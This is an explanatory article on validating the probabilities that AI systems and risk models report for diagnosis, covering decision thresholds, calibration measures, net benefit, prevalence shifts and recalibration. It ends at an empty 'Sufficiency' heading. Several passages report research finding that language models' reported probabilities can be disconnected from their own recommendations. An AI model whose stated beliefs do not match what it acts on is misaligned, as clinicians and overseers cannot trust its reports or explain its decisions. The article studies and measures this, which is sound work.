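# Validating the probabilities that AI systems report in clinical diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions

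## Why a diagnostic probability needs more than an accuracy check

A diagnostic probability is a numerical estimate of the chance that a patient has a particular condition, given the symptoms, history and test results available. Clinicians use these estimates, explicitly or intuitively, to decide whether to order a scan, start a drug or send someone home. Statistical risk calculators have supplied them for decades. Language models, which are AI systems that produce text, now supply them too. Anyone can type in a patient's history and ask how likely pneumonia is.

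Validating a diagnostic probability means checking that people can rely on it for the decision it informs. Studies of language models in medicine mostly check only accuracy, the share of cases where the model's answer is right. The 2026 scoping review *Large language models in healthcare* found that only a minority of studies reported whether the confidence a model expresses matches how often it is correct. Accuracy matters, but measuring it reduces each probability to a yes or no and discards the number itself. It also counts every mistake equally, whether the mistake sends a healthy person for a blood test or sends a person with sepsis home.

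### The parts of a diagnostic decision

Decision theory treats diagnosis as a decision made when nobody can directly observe whether the patient is ill, but evidence gives a probability of illness. The available actions are to test or not, to treat or not, and in some set-ups to defer, which means making no diagnosis and leaving the decision to someone else. Each action has a cost that depends on whether the patient is ill. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, a 2024 account of the theory, counts medical, monetary and psychosocial harms among these costs. It defines the best action as the one with the lowest expected cost, which is the average of the action's costs if the patient is ill and if the patient is not, weighted by the probability of each.

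A recommendation depends on both the probability of a diagnosis and how bad each possible error would be. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, a study of emergency triage, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) point out that two clinicians can agree on the chance of an emergency and still recommend different actions because one is more concerned about missing an emergency. A crowded city emergency department and a remote clinic may have good reasons to weigh errors differently. So a bad recommendation doesn't by itself show whether the probability, the weighting of errors, or both were wrong.

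*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three probabilities that are easy to confuse: the true chance of illness given the evidence, the chance the decision-maker acts on, and the chance the decision-maker reports when asked. It warns that the probability a language model reports may be text with no connection to any of the model's other outputs or decisions.

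### Where an AI system's number comes from

*Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of probabilities for sepsis, arrhythmia and heart failure, using the records of 660 hospital patients. One source was a classifier, a statistical program that turns vital signs and lab results into a score between 0 and 1 after learning from patients whose diagnoses physicians had already settled. Two others used language models, which compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the first, the researchers asked whether the patient had sepsis, offered the answers "A. Yes" and "B. No", and compared the probabilities of the two options. In the second, they asked how likely sepsis was and took the percentage that the model wrote, which is its reported probability.

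The probabilities of the answer options always fell between 0.323 and 0.337, a range too narrow to be useful for telling sick patients from well ones. The models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B, are far behind current ones, so this result is a poor guide to what language models can do now. But training on text still fits token probabilities to the next word, not to the frequency of sepsis on a ward.

Token probabilities also depend on the prompt, sometimes strongly. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five open models and changed only the text in front of them. The average score of those answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. One precaution is to read the written number and the token probability from a single response, so that a gap between them can't come from a difference in prompts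 or images. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) does this for a model that sorts images of bowel tissue into nine classes. Neither number is the obvious default. *TRIAGE* (2026), a method for predicting patients' risk from irregular series of measurements, uses the token probability, partly because it is finer-grained. One model produced 1,375 distinct values on the test set.

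Kim and Kang measured confidence in an answer, which differs from the chance of disease. A model's stated confidence that pneumonia is the best of five listed diagnoses can be 90% while its reported probability of pneumonia is 40%.

### From the costs of errors to a decision threshold

Suppose the choice is whether to send a patient for a test. Correct decisions cost nothing, a missed case (a false negative) costs $C_{FN}$, and a false alarm (a false positive) costs $C_{FP}$. Let $p$ be the chance of disease. Testing is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. Not testing is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Testing is therefore the cheaper choice when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

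$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold. If a missed case is 9 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/(1+9), or 10%. A clinic with that threshold accepts up to nine needless tests for each ill patient it finds. *The threshold model revisited* traces this argument to Pauker and Kassirer, who asked at what probability of disease a doctor should be indifferent between treating and not treating.

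In practice correct decisions have costs too. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, give the fuller formula, with $C_{TP}$ for an ill patient who gets the intervention and $C_{TN}$ for a healthy one who doesn't:

$$t=\frac{C_{FP}-C_{TN}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}-C_{TP}-C_{TN}}.$$

One example uses ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The example measures the harm of each outcome by the rough percentage of women who die or suffer severe harm: 95 for a missed cancer, 15 for a cancer that surgeons find and treat, 5 for needless surgery, and 0 for a benign tumour left alone. These figures put the threshold for surgery at a 5/85, or about 6%, chance of cancer.

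Other people would weigh a missed case against a false alarm differently. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) report that clinicians from different countries arrived at thresholds from 5% to 40% for the same ovarian model. Thresholds vary even more across diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which doctors may treat even when it isn't very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, for which they want to be nearly certain before starting chemotherapy. Even a 50% cut-off assumes that a missed case and a false alarm are equally bad, which Wynants and colleagues consider rarely appropriate.

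### Two systems with the same accuracy

Suppose that, of 1,000 patients, 800 have a true disease risk of 2% and the other 200 have a risk of 20%, so 16 + 40 = 56 are ill. System A reports 2% for the first group and 20% for the second. System B tells the same two groups apart but reports 1% and 6%.

With a 50% cut-off, both systems classify everyone as healthy. They are right about the 944 people who are healthy, so both have an accuracy of 94.4%. They also rank the patients identically, so both have an AUROC of 0.77. This is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all of the ovarian model's probabilities by 100 would not change its AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be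 advised against advanced surgery.

Suppose a clinic uses the 10% threshold that follows from costs of 9 and 1, and that the test finds the disease in everyone who has it.

| At the 10% threshold | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients sent for testing | 200 | 0 |
| Cases found | 40 | 0 |
| Cases missed | 16 | 56 |
| False alarms | 160 | 0 |
| Total cost of errors | 304 | 504 |
| Accuracy | 82.4% | 94.4% |

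A's errors cost 16 × 9 + 160 = 304. B's cost 56 × 9 = 504, the same as if the clinic had no system and tested nobody. B is still more accurate at the threshold the clinic uses, so choosing by accuracy would select the system with the more costly errors.

Because B's ranking is fine, its decisions can easily be made to match A's by using a threshold between 1% and 6%. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest a similar fix for language models, in which each hospital chooses the threshold using a sample of its own reviewed cases. This works as long as the ranking stays informative and the relationship between the reported probabilities and the outcomes doesn't change. It doesn't help a patient who reads "6%" and takes it to be their actual risk.

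Real risk calculators show the same pattern. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But at the traditional 20% risk threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, while Framingham would select 206. Framingham overestimates risk, so using it would lead to considerable overtreatment despite its slightly higher AUROC.

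A system's accuracy can look acceptable even when it misses many emergencies. In a test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, caught 48% of emergencies and wrongly referred about 10% of the other cases. Only 64 of the 576 cases were emergencies, so its accuracy was about 85%, lower than the 89% it would have scored by referring nobody.

### Ranking, frequencies and actions

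There are three things to ask about a system's probabilities, and a good answer to one doesn't settle the others:

- Does the system rank ill patients above healthy ones? This is discrimination.
- Do its numbers match frequencies, so that of the patients given 20%, about 20% have the disease? This is calibration.
- Do its numbers account for what it does, so that its recommendations make sense as a response to the probability it reports and some set of costs?

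Systems A and B differ only in calibration. The example does not cover how a system acts on its probabilities, because the clinic applied the threshold. A language model will often make its own recommendation, which can be inconsistent with the probability it reports.

A person can report a probability in good faith, act on it, and be badly miscalibrated. Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, surveyed 553 US primary care practitioners about, among others, a 35-year-old smoker with a fever and a productive cough. The median estimate for pneumonia was 80%, where the evidence supports 25–42%. After a negative chest X-ray the median was still 50% (evidence: 10–19%), and 72.5% of the practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics anyway. For someone who really believes there is an even chance of pneumonia,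 that is a sensible thing to do. The decisions broadly fit the numbers, and the numbers are wrong. (There is some doubt about how firmly the respondents held them. Remarks from participants suggested that practitioners often don't think in probabilities at all.)

Probability estimates can also improve without changing decisions. *You Can Lead a Horse to Water* (Poses, Cebul and Wigton, 1995) studied doctors at a student health service before and after training in how to judge the probability of strep throat. Their overestimates shrank markedly, but they prescribed antibiotics to 40% of patients after the training, compared with 34.5% before. The lower estimates may still have been above the threshold at which these doctors treat. But the relationship between patients' clinical features and their treatment also barely changed, which fits a simpler explanation that the doctors prescribed based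 on the features and estimated the probability separately.

A hypothetical system C reports the same probabilities as A, 2% and 20%, but recommends testing every fourth patient in each group. C is perfectly calibrated, because calibration depends only on the reported probabilities and the outcomes. Yet its recommendations find only 14 of the 56 cases and raise 236 false alarms. If each missed case counts as much as 9 false alarms, C's errors total 42 × 9 + 236 = 614, compared with 56 × 9 = 504 for testing nobody.

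Current language models are nowhere near as bad as C, but they can still be strong on one of the three properties and weak on another. In the triage study, Yamin and colleagues asked models for the chance of an emergency in one query and for a recommendation in another. On the main set of cases, the AUROCs ranged from 0.95 to 0.99, but most of the models were poorly calibrated. When the prompt included no information about costs, the weight that the recommendations implied for missed emergencies varied between models, and even within a model depending on how much reasoning it did. Accuracy and calibration also differed in medical question answering, where *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* ranked Google's Gemini 2.5 second in accuracy and fifth in calibration.

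Whether a reported probability explains a system's action matters most when someone wants to know why the system acted as it did. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, observe that the same choice can reflect quite different weightings of errors, depending on the belief behind it. Suppose a system that minimises expected loss sends a patient for testing. If it acted on a probability of 20%, it must weigh a missed case at least 4 times as heavily as a false alarm. If it acted on 6%, the minimum is nearly 16 times. Similarly, a medical model that doesn't ask a patient the follow-up questions it should may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may give great weight to not bothering the patient, and a developer would fix these problems differently. The reported probability helps distinguish between such explanations only if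 it is related to the decision.

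## How calibration and usefulness for decisions are measured

Miscalibrated probabilities may be too low for everyone, too extreme at both ends, or wrong only near the decision threshold. No single measure detects all of these errors, and a system can score nearly perfectly on some measures and still be useless for the decision at hand. In the earlier 1,000-patient example, system A reports the true risks, 2% for 800 patients and 20% for 200, while system B reports 1% and 6% for the same groups.

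### Comparing reported probabilities with frequencies

A reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the reported probability on the horizontal axis and the proportion of patients who are ill on the vertical axis. A calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal, as A's do. B's points, (1%, 2%) and (6%, 20%), lie above the diagonal because B underestimates risk. Real systems usually report many different probabilities, so researchers sort patients into five or ten groups by reported probability or draw a smooth curve through the outcomes.

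Calibration-in-the-large looks only at the overall level. One version is the ratio of observed to expected cases. Write $p_i$ for the probability reported for patient $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if that patient is ill and 0 if not. The expected number of cases is the sum of the reported probabilities:

$$\text{O:E}=\frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

B's reports add up to 8 + 12 = 20 expected cases. There are 56, so the ratio is 2.8.

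The calibration slope describes the spread of the reports. It is the number $\beta$ in a logistic regression of the outcome on the log odds of the reported probability:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{1-P(y=1)}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A slope of 1 is ideal. If the slope is below 1, the reported probabilities are too close to 0% and 100%. If it is above 1, as with B's slope of 1.36, they are too close together. When Van Calster and colleagues checked ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women, its slope was 0.93, so the spread was about right, but its O:E ratio was 1.23, which means its probabilities were too low on average.

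Expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps in the reliability diagram. With $N_g$ patients in group $g$, a mean report of $\bar p_g$ and an observed proportion of $\bar y_g$, it is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_g \frac{N_g}{N}\,\lvert \bar p_g-\bar y_g\rvert .$$

For B this is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 14 = 3.6 percentage points. Despite this seemingly small error, a clinic that relied on B and tested patients at a 10% risk threshold would test nobody. Another system could report 6.5% for the low-risk patients and 20% for the others. Its ECE would also be 3.6 points, but at the same threshold it would lead to the same decisions as A. The ECE does not show the direction of an error or whether the error moves a patient across the threshold.

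An ECE of zero doesn't guarantee usefulness either. Because 56 of the 1,000 patients are ill, a system that reports 5.6% for every patient is perfectly calibrated, but it can't help anyone decide whom to test. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with the "climatological forecast", which gives the same probability every day.

### The Brier score and the log score

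The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, is the average squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome:

$$\text{BS}=\frac1N\sum_i (p_i-y_i)^2 .$$

Lower is better. If patients with the same reported probability form a group, and $\bar y$ is the overall prevalence, the score splits into three parts:

$$\text{BS}=\underbrace{\sum_g \tfrac{N_g}{N}(\bar p_g-\bar y_g)^2}_{\text{calibration}}-\underbrace{\sum_g \tfrac{N_g}{N}(\bar y_g-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}} .$$

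The calibration term penalizes gaps between reported and actual risks, while the resolution term gives credit for separating patients into groups whose actual risks differ. The uncertainty term depends only on prevalence, so it is 0.0529 for every system. A and B have the same resolution, 0.0052, because they separate the same two groups, but B has a calibration penalty of 0.0040 and A has none. The system that reports 5.6% for everyone has no calibration penalty and no resolution.

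The log score (also log loss or cross-entropy) uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

$$\text{LS}=-\frac1N\sum_i\big[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big].$$

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. For a patient who is ill, reporting a 10% probability of illness adds 2.3 to the sum, reporting 0.1% adds 6.9, and reporting 0% makes the whole score infinite. One patient can add at most 1 to the Brier sum.

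| | System A | System B | 5.6% for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 3.6 points | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.0477 | 0.0517 | 0.0529 |
| Log score | 0.179 | 0.204 | 0.216 |
| Net benefit at the 10% threshold | 0.022 | 0 | 0 |

The Brier score reflects both calibration and resolution, so it can rank systems differently from the ECE. Abou-Bakr, Saad and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked two language models to divide 100% among four blistering diseases of the mouth in each of 200 cases. Claude Opus 4.7 had a slightly better Brier score than Gemini Pro 3 (0.0468 against 0.0558), though the difference could be chance. Gemini had a much lower ECE for its top diagnosis (0.083 against 0.251). Claude also rated its confidence in each answer, and it seems to have been underconfident, because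 97.9% of the answers it rated as moderately confident (defined as 50–79%) were right. Claude separated the diseases very well, which made up for its poorer calibration in the Brier score.

Both scores are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. Suppose it believes that the chance of disease is $q$ and reports $p$. Its expected Brier score is

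$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is lowest when $p=q$. For the log score, the expected value is $-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Its slope with respect to $p$ is zero only where $q/p=(1-q)/(1-p)$, which again gives $p=q$.

Some plausible alternatives fail this test. One is absolute error, whose expected value is $q(1-p)+(1-q)p$. For any $q$ below 50%, this is lowest at $p=0$. In the example, a system that reports 0% for everyone has a mean absolute error of 0.056, lower than the 0.095 for A, which reports every risk correctly. According to Van Calster and colleagues, accuracy is also improper at any threshold other than 50%.

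The statistician Mark Schervish showed that every proper score is a weighted average of the losses from yes-or-no decisions at different thresholds, and Flores and colleagues build on this result. The Brier score weights all thresholds from 0 to 100% equally. A and B lead to different decisions only at thresholds of 1–2% and 6–20%, or 15% of the range, so their Brier scores are close. Half the Brier score's weight goes to thresholds above 50%, where a false alarm counts as worse than a missed case, which is a strange standard for most diagnostic tests. The log score spreads its weight evenly over the log odds of the threshold, a range that Flores and colleagues consider far too wide to be clinically useful. They propose a version limited to a range of prevalences that experts think plausible.

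### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit evaluates decisions at one threshold $t$. It is the number of true positives (TP) minus the number of false positives (FP) weighted by the odds at the threshold, per patient:

$$\text{NB}=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

At the 10% threshold, the weight is 1/9, meaning that a false alarm is treated as one-ninth as harmful as a missed case. Per 1,000 patients, system A finds 40 cases with 160 false alarms, so its net benefit is 0.040 − 0.160/9 = 0.022, equivalent to finding 22 cases with no false alarms. System B and the 5.6% system send nobody for testing, so their net benefit is 0. Testing everyone gives 0.056 − 0.944/9 = −0.049, which is worse than testing nobody. A system that overestimated risk enough to put every patient above 10% would have the same net benefit as testing everyone, however well it ranked the patients.

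Vickers and Elkin introduced the decision curve, a graph of net benefit against the threshold, in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It compares a system with testing everyone and testing nobody, and needs no data beyond the validation sample. In the example, A and B have the same curve from 2% to 6% because both send the same 200 patients for testing. At 5%, both have a net benefit of 0.032, compared with 0.006 for testing everyone. Above 6%, B's net benefit drops to zero, while A's stays positive until 20%. A is therefore more useful than B to a clinic with a threshold of 10%, but not to one with a threshold of 5%.

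That makes the choice of thresholds important, and the validation data can't determine it. A decision curve is only as good as the range of thresholds that clinicians have agreed on. Often they haven't agreed on one, so analysts have to pick it. *Accelerometry and dual-scale neighborhood indicators for screening of MoCA-defined cognitive impairment* centres its curve on the proportion of participants with impairment, 67.5%, and extends it 20 percentage points either way. A threshold of 67.5% treats a false alarm as about twice as bad as a missed case, which is hard to justify for screening. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* takes a better approach, plotting thresholds from 5% to 95% but fixing 5–30% in advance as the range to interpret. Within that range, a missed cancer is weighted from 19 times as heavily as an unnecessary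 referral, at the 5% threshold, down to 2.33 times, at 30%.

Leaving the thresholds out doesn't avoid the judgement, though. Accuracy treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and the Brier score averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Clinicians also don't have to agree on one threshold. For example, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one at every threshold from 5% to 40%, the range of clinicians' thresholds. The objection is stronger when two systems' net benefit curves cross inside the range, because then someone has to decide which thresholds matter more.

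*Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (Van Calster and colleagues, *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2025) recommends reporting the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot that shows the reported probabilities separately for ill and healthy patients. Many studies omit some of these. According to *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk scores for heart surgery, reviewers of machine-learning models repeatedly find that calibration is omitted most often.

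Using a model can harm patients even when it scores well on all these measures, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) point out. If doctors withhold a treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome, patients may do badly without it, which makes the prediction look well calibrated. This mostly affects predictions of future outcomes, since a prediction doesn't change whether someone already has pneumonia.

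### Measuring calibration by its cost to a decision-maker

Net benefit requires a threshold, which depends on the user, and the people who validate a system often don't know who will use it. Recent theoretical work examines how much any user could lose by taking the reported probabilities at face value. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) scale the losses from the two kinds of error to add up to 1, so that at a 10% threshold a false alarm counts as a loss of 0.1 and a missed case as 0.9. They prove that such a user's loss per patient exceeds the loss from the best possible use of the same reports by at most the ECE.

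For B that limit is 0.036. The actual extra loss is largest for thresholds just above 6%, where it is 0.028, and falls to 0.020 at a threshold of 10%. These numbers are small only because the disease is uncommon. At the 10% threshold, the whole advantage of using A over testing nobody is also 0.020. An ECE of a few percentage points can therefore eliminate a system's entire benefit when few patients are ill.

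Hu and Wu, in *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024), based a measure called Calibration Decision Loss on this kind of loss. It uses swap regret, which is what a user could have gained by consistently replacing one action with another, for example by testing everyone they had decided not to test because of the reports. Calibration Decision Loss is the largest swap regret over all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. It is zero only for a perfectly calibrated system.

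Nobody can reliably estimate swap regret, the loss that could have been avoided by choosing the best action in hindsight for each reported probability, from a sample. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a perfectly calibrated system reports probabilities spread continuously between 1/3 and 2/3. Each probability occurs only once in any sample, so the best action in hindsight can be chosen separately for each patient. The measured loss is therefore always at least 1/9, however many patients the sample includes, even though the true loss is zero. The unbinned expected calibration error (ECE) has the same problem when a system reports probabilities on a continuous scale.

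Rossellini and colleagues propose a way out, called cutoff calibration error. It looks at every interval of reported probabilities, adds up the differences between outcomes and reports within the interval, divides by the total number of patients and takes the largest result in absolute terms. A small value guarantees that no sensible change of threshold would help much. It doesn't rule out gains from strange policies, but as they say, nobody carries an umbrella only when the forecast chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. The measure is possible to estimate, although the proven guarantee is weak in samples of ordinary size. By their formula, it takes about 200,000 patients to be 95% sure of an error below 0.05. (Typical errors should be smaller, since the formula covers the worst case.)

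Bairaktari and colleagues object that limiting the policies in this way is somewhat arbitrary and weakens the guarantee. Their own measure keeps all the policies but assumes that users round the probabilities before acting on them, as a clinician who thinks in steps of 5% already does. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure, rankECE, which it presents as both possible to estimate and informative about decisions. It's too early to tell which of these measures will be useful in medicine.

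### What makes calibration estimates unreliable

The choice of groups, or bins, can hide an error completely. Suppose a system reports 5% for the 800 low-risk patients and 8% for the 200 high-risk ones. With ten bins of equal width, all the patients fall in the bin from 0 to 10%. The mean report and the proportion of ill patients are both 5.6%, so the ECE is zero. With a separate bin for each reported number, the ECE is 4.8 points. Equal-width bins are particularly bad for uncommon diseases, where almost all the reports are low. Bins with equal numbers of patients help, but can still group patients with very different reports.

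Small samples, by contrast, raise the ECE, because chance gaps between predicted and observed rates count as errors and never cancel out. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 people, with a prevalence of about 30%, and calculated the ECE of the exact probabilities that had generated the outcomes. The average was 0.033 (3.3 percentage points), when the true value was zero. The bias is smaller if a system uses only a few distinct probabilities. System A would show an average of about 0.8 points in samples of 1,000. An ECE therefore means little without the value that a perfectly calibrated system would get in a sample of the same size.

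In a validation study, the number of ill patients matters more than the total number of patients. A bin of 50 patients with a true risk of 2% has a 36% chance of containing no ill patients. Early recommendations for validation were to include at least 100 to 200 people in the smaller outcome group. To find 100 cases, a study would need about 1,800 patients at a prevalence of 5.6%, and about 100,000 for a disease that affects one person in 1,000.

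Good overall calibration can also hide errors within subgroups. Suppose A's 200 high-risk patients are really 100 people with a 5% risk and 100 with a 35% risk. Forty of the 200 are still ill, so A remains perfectly calibrated overall, but it overestimates the risk fourfold for the first group and underestimates it for the second. Testing only the second group would raise the net benefit at the 10% threshold from 0.022 to 0.028. If the groups correspond to something that doctors record, such as age or sex, separate calibration plots would show the difference.

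Flores and colleagues compared predictions of death in intensive care for African American and Caucasian patients. The predictions separated survivors from non-survivors better among the African American patients, but they were badly miscalibrated for that group and had almost no calibration loss for the Caucasian patients. African American patients made up only about a tenth of the dataset, and about 10% of patients died, so the authors treat the result as an illustration and don't generalise from it.

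### When the prevalence changes

A system that is calibrated in one hospital can be miscalibrated in another just because the disease is more or less common there. Suppose a screening clinic where 1% of patients have the disease adopts system A, and that its ill patients resemble the ill patients in the original sample and its healthy patients resemble the healthy ones. In that sample, A reported a 20% risk for 40 of the 56 ill patients (71.4%) and 160 of the 944 healthy ones (16.9%). Of 1,000 patients at the clinic, 10 are ill and 990 are healthy, so A will report 20% for about 7 ill patients and 168 healthy ones. The actual risk in this group is 7/175, or about 4%.

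Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting. If $\pi_0$ is the old prevalence and $\pi$ the new one, then

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

A reported 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. The prevalence odds fall from 0.0593 to 0.0101, a factor of 0.170. Multiplying the reported odds by this factor gives 0.0426, or a probability of 4.1%. The same calculation turns a reported 2% into 0.35%.

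If the clinic ignores this and tests at 10%, it tests all 175 patients in the higher group, and A's net benefit is −0.012. At the same threshold, A was useful in the first hospital but does harm in the second. After the correction, no patient reaches 10%, so the clinic tests no one.

The correction is valid only if nothing but the prevalence has changed. It fails if the screening clinic sees milder cases, which are harder to tell from healthy people. It also requires a good estimate of the new prevalence and a setting where the original probabilities were calibrated. For a statistical model, that setting is usually the population it was developed on. A language model may have no such setting, in which case someone has to compare its reported probabilities with outcomes locally.

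### Recalibration

Recalibration uses such a comparison to replace each reported probability with a better one. Logistic recalibration, which is similar to Platt scaling in machine learning, fits the same regression as the calibration slope and takes its prediction as the new probability. For B the fit is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=2.35+1.36\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which turns 1% into 2% and 6% into 20%. B becomes identical to A, and its net benefit at 10% rises from 0 to 0.022.

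Isotonic regression assumes only that the risk never falls as the reported probability rises. It sorts the patients by reported probability, and wherever a group has a lower proportion of ill patients than the group before it, it merges the two and gives both the combined proportion, so the recalibrated probabilities rise in steps. Rossellini and colleagues prove that its cutoff calibration error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, whatever the data look like. They also show that logistic recalibration has no such guarantee, by constructing a case in which it stays miscalibrated even with unlimited data because the true relationship doesn't have the logistic shape. But logistic recalibration estimates only two numbers, so it can work with far fewer patients than isotonic regression, whose lowest and highest steps may be estimated from only a handful.

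Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX. The ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.017 and the Brier score from 0.133 to 0.118, while the AUROC stayed at 0.91. They fitted and tested the correction on the same 894 women, which makes it look better than it would on new patients. Accuracy at the 10% threshold fell from 79% to 69%, because the corrected probabilities put more women above the threshold, most of them with benign tumours. Anyone who judged the correction by accuracy would have rejected it. Net benefit at 10% barely changed, from 0.443 to 0.444, so better calibration made little difference to the value of decisions at that threshold.

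Recalibration can't add information. Logistic recalibration with a positive slope keeps patients in the same order, and isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses two patients. Neither can improve the system that reports 5.6% for everyone. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* that the best use of the reported number alone is to recalibrate it and then apply the threshold implied by the harms and benefits of each decision. Moving the threshold on the original numbers works equally well if the calibration curve never falls, and takes just as much data.

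The remaining loss comes from giving the same number to patients whose risks differ, which Perez-Lebel and colleagues call grouping loss. If A's high-risk group consists of people at 5% and people at 35%, recalibration still gives all of them 20%. Only a system that uses more of what is known about each patient can separate them. Recalibration has a further limit for language models. In experiments that paired reported probabilities with decisions, the models' decisions contained information about whether patients were ill that was missing from the recalibrated probabilities.

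## What a true belief report implies about actions

A system may give two patients the same probability of illness but recommend a test for only one of them. If the patients it recommends for testing turn out to be ill more often than others given the same probability, its recommendations contain information that its reported probabilities leave out. In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) use this observation to work out what must be true of a system's actions if it acts on the probabilities it reports.

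Economists and psychologists can't observe people's beliefs either, so they can't check a reported belief against the real one. A common remedy is to pay people for good forecasts. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a version in which a person who reports a probability $x$ gets $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if the event happens and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. The payment is one dollar minus the Brier score, so anyone who wants to maximise their expected winnings should report the probability they believe.

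The payment only makes honesty the best choice if the researcher is right about what the person wants. Suppose someone believes the chance is 30% but values money by its square root, which makes them averse to risk. Their best report is about 35%, because moving towards 50% narrows the gap between the good payout and the bad one. Researchers can at least assume that people prefer more money to less. A language model can't receive the money, and as Herrmann and Levinstein note, it's unclear that it would care about money even if it had a bank account.

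Researchers who study people therefore often judge a way of asking for beliefs by how well the answers predict behaviour. Yamin and colleagues apply the same test to language models. Asking a person for a probability can change what that person does next, but researchers can ask a model for the probability in one conversation and the action in another, so neither answer influences the other. They can also repeat both questions many times to estimate how often the model chooses each action.

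### A near-rational agent

Yamin and colleagues use the standard of a near-rational agent, or perturbed utility maximiser, which tends towards actions with higher expected utility but does not always choose the best one. Requiring the best action every time would be too strict, since language models sometimes give different recommendations for the same case.

Let $\theta$ be 1 if the patient is ill and 0 if not, and let $b_\theta$ be the probability that the agent gives to each state. The utility $u(a,\theta)$ of action $a$ is the negative of its cost. The action's expected utility is

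$$v_a(b)=\sum_\theta b_\theta\,u(a,\theta).$$

The agent chooses a set of probabilities $\lambda_a$, one for each action, to maximise

$$\sum_a \lambda_a v_a(b)-C(\lambda).$$

Without $C$, the agent would put all the probability on the best action. $C$ is a penalty that makes some patterns of choice less attractive, such as always choosing the same action. It has to be strictly convex, meaning it curves upwards everywhere, with no straight stretches. This guarantees a single best pattern of choice for each belief.

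The best-known example is the softmax chooser, which results from the penalty $C(\lambda)=\tau\sum_a\lambda_a\ln\lambda_a$:

$$\Pr(a)=\frac{e^{v_a(b)/\tau}}{\sum_{a'}e^{v_{a'}(b)/\tau}}.$$

With the earlier costs of 9 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, and with $\tau=0.5$, this agent tests 17% of the patients it believes have a 2% risk, half of those at 10%, and 88% of those at 20%. A smaller $\tau$ makes its choices more consistent, and a very large one makes them close to random.

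The theory requires that the utility of an action depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill, but it doesn't assume a softmax or any particular values for these utilities. The evidence can therefore affect the agent's choice only by changing its belief. Without this restriction, the theory would be compatible with any behaviour. If a system declined to test a 54-year-old with chest pain, one could always say that it prefers not to test 54-year-olds with chest pain. Wilder, a co-author of the paper, argues in a blog post that sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour, so the explanation needs some standard of rationality to be useful.

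### Sufficiency

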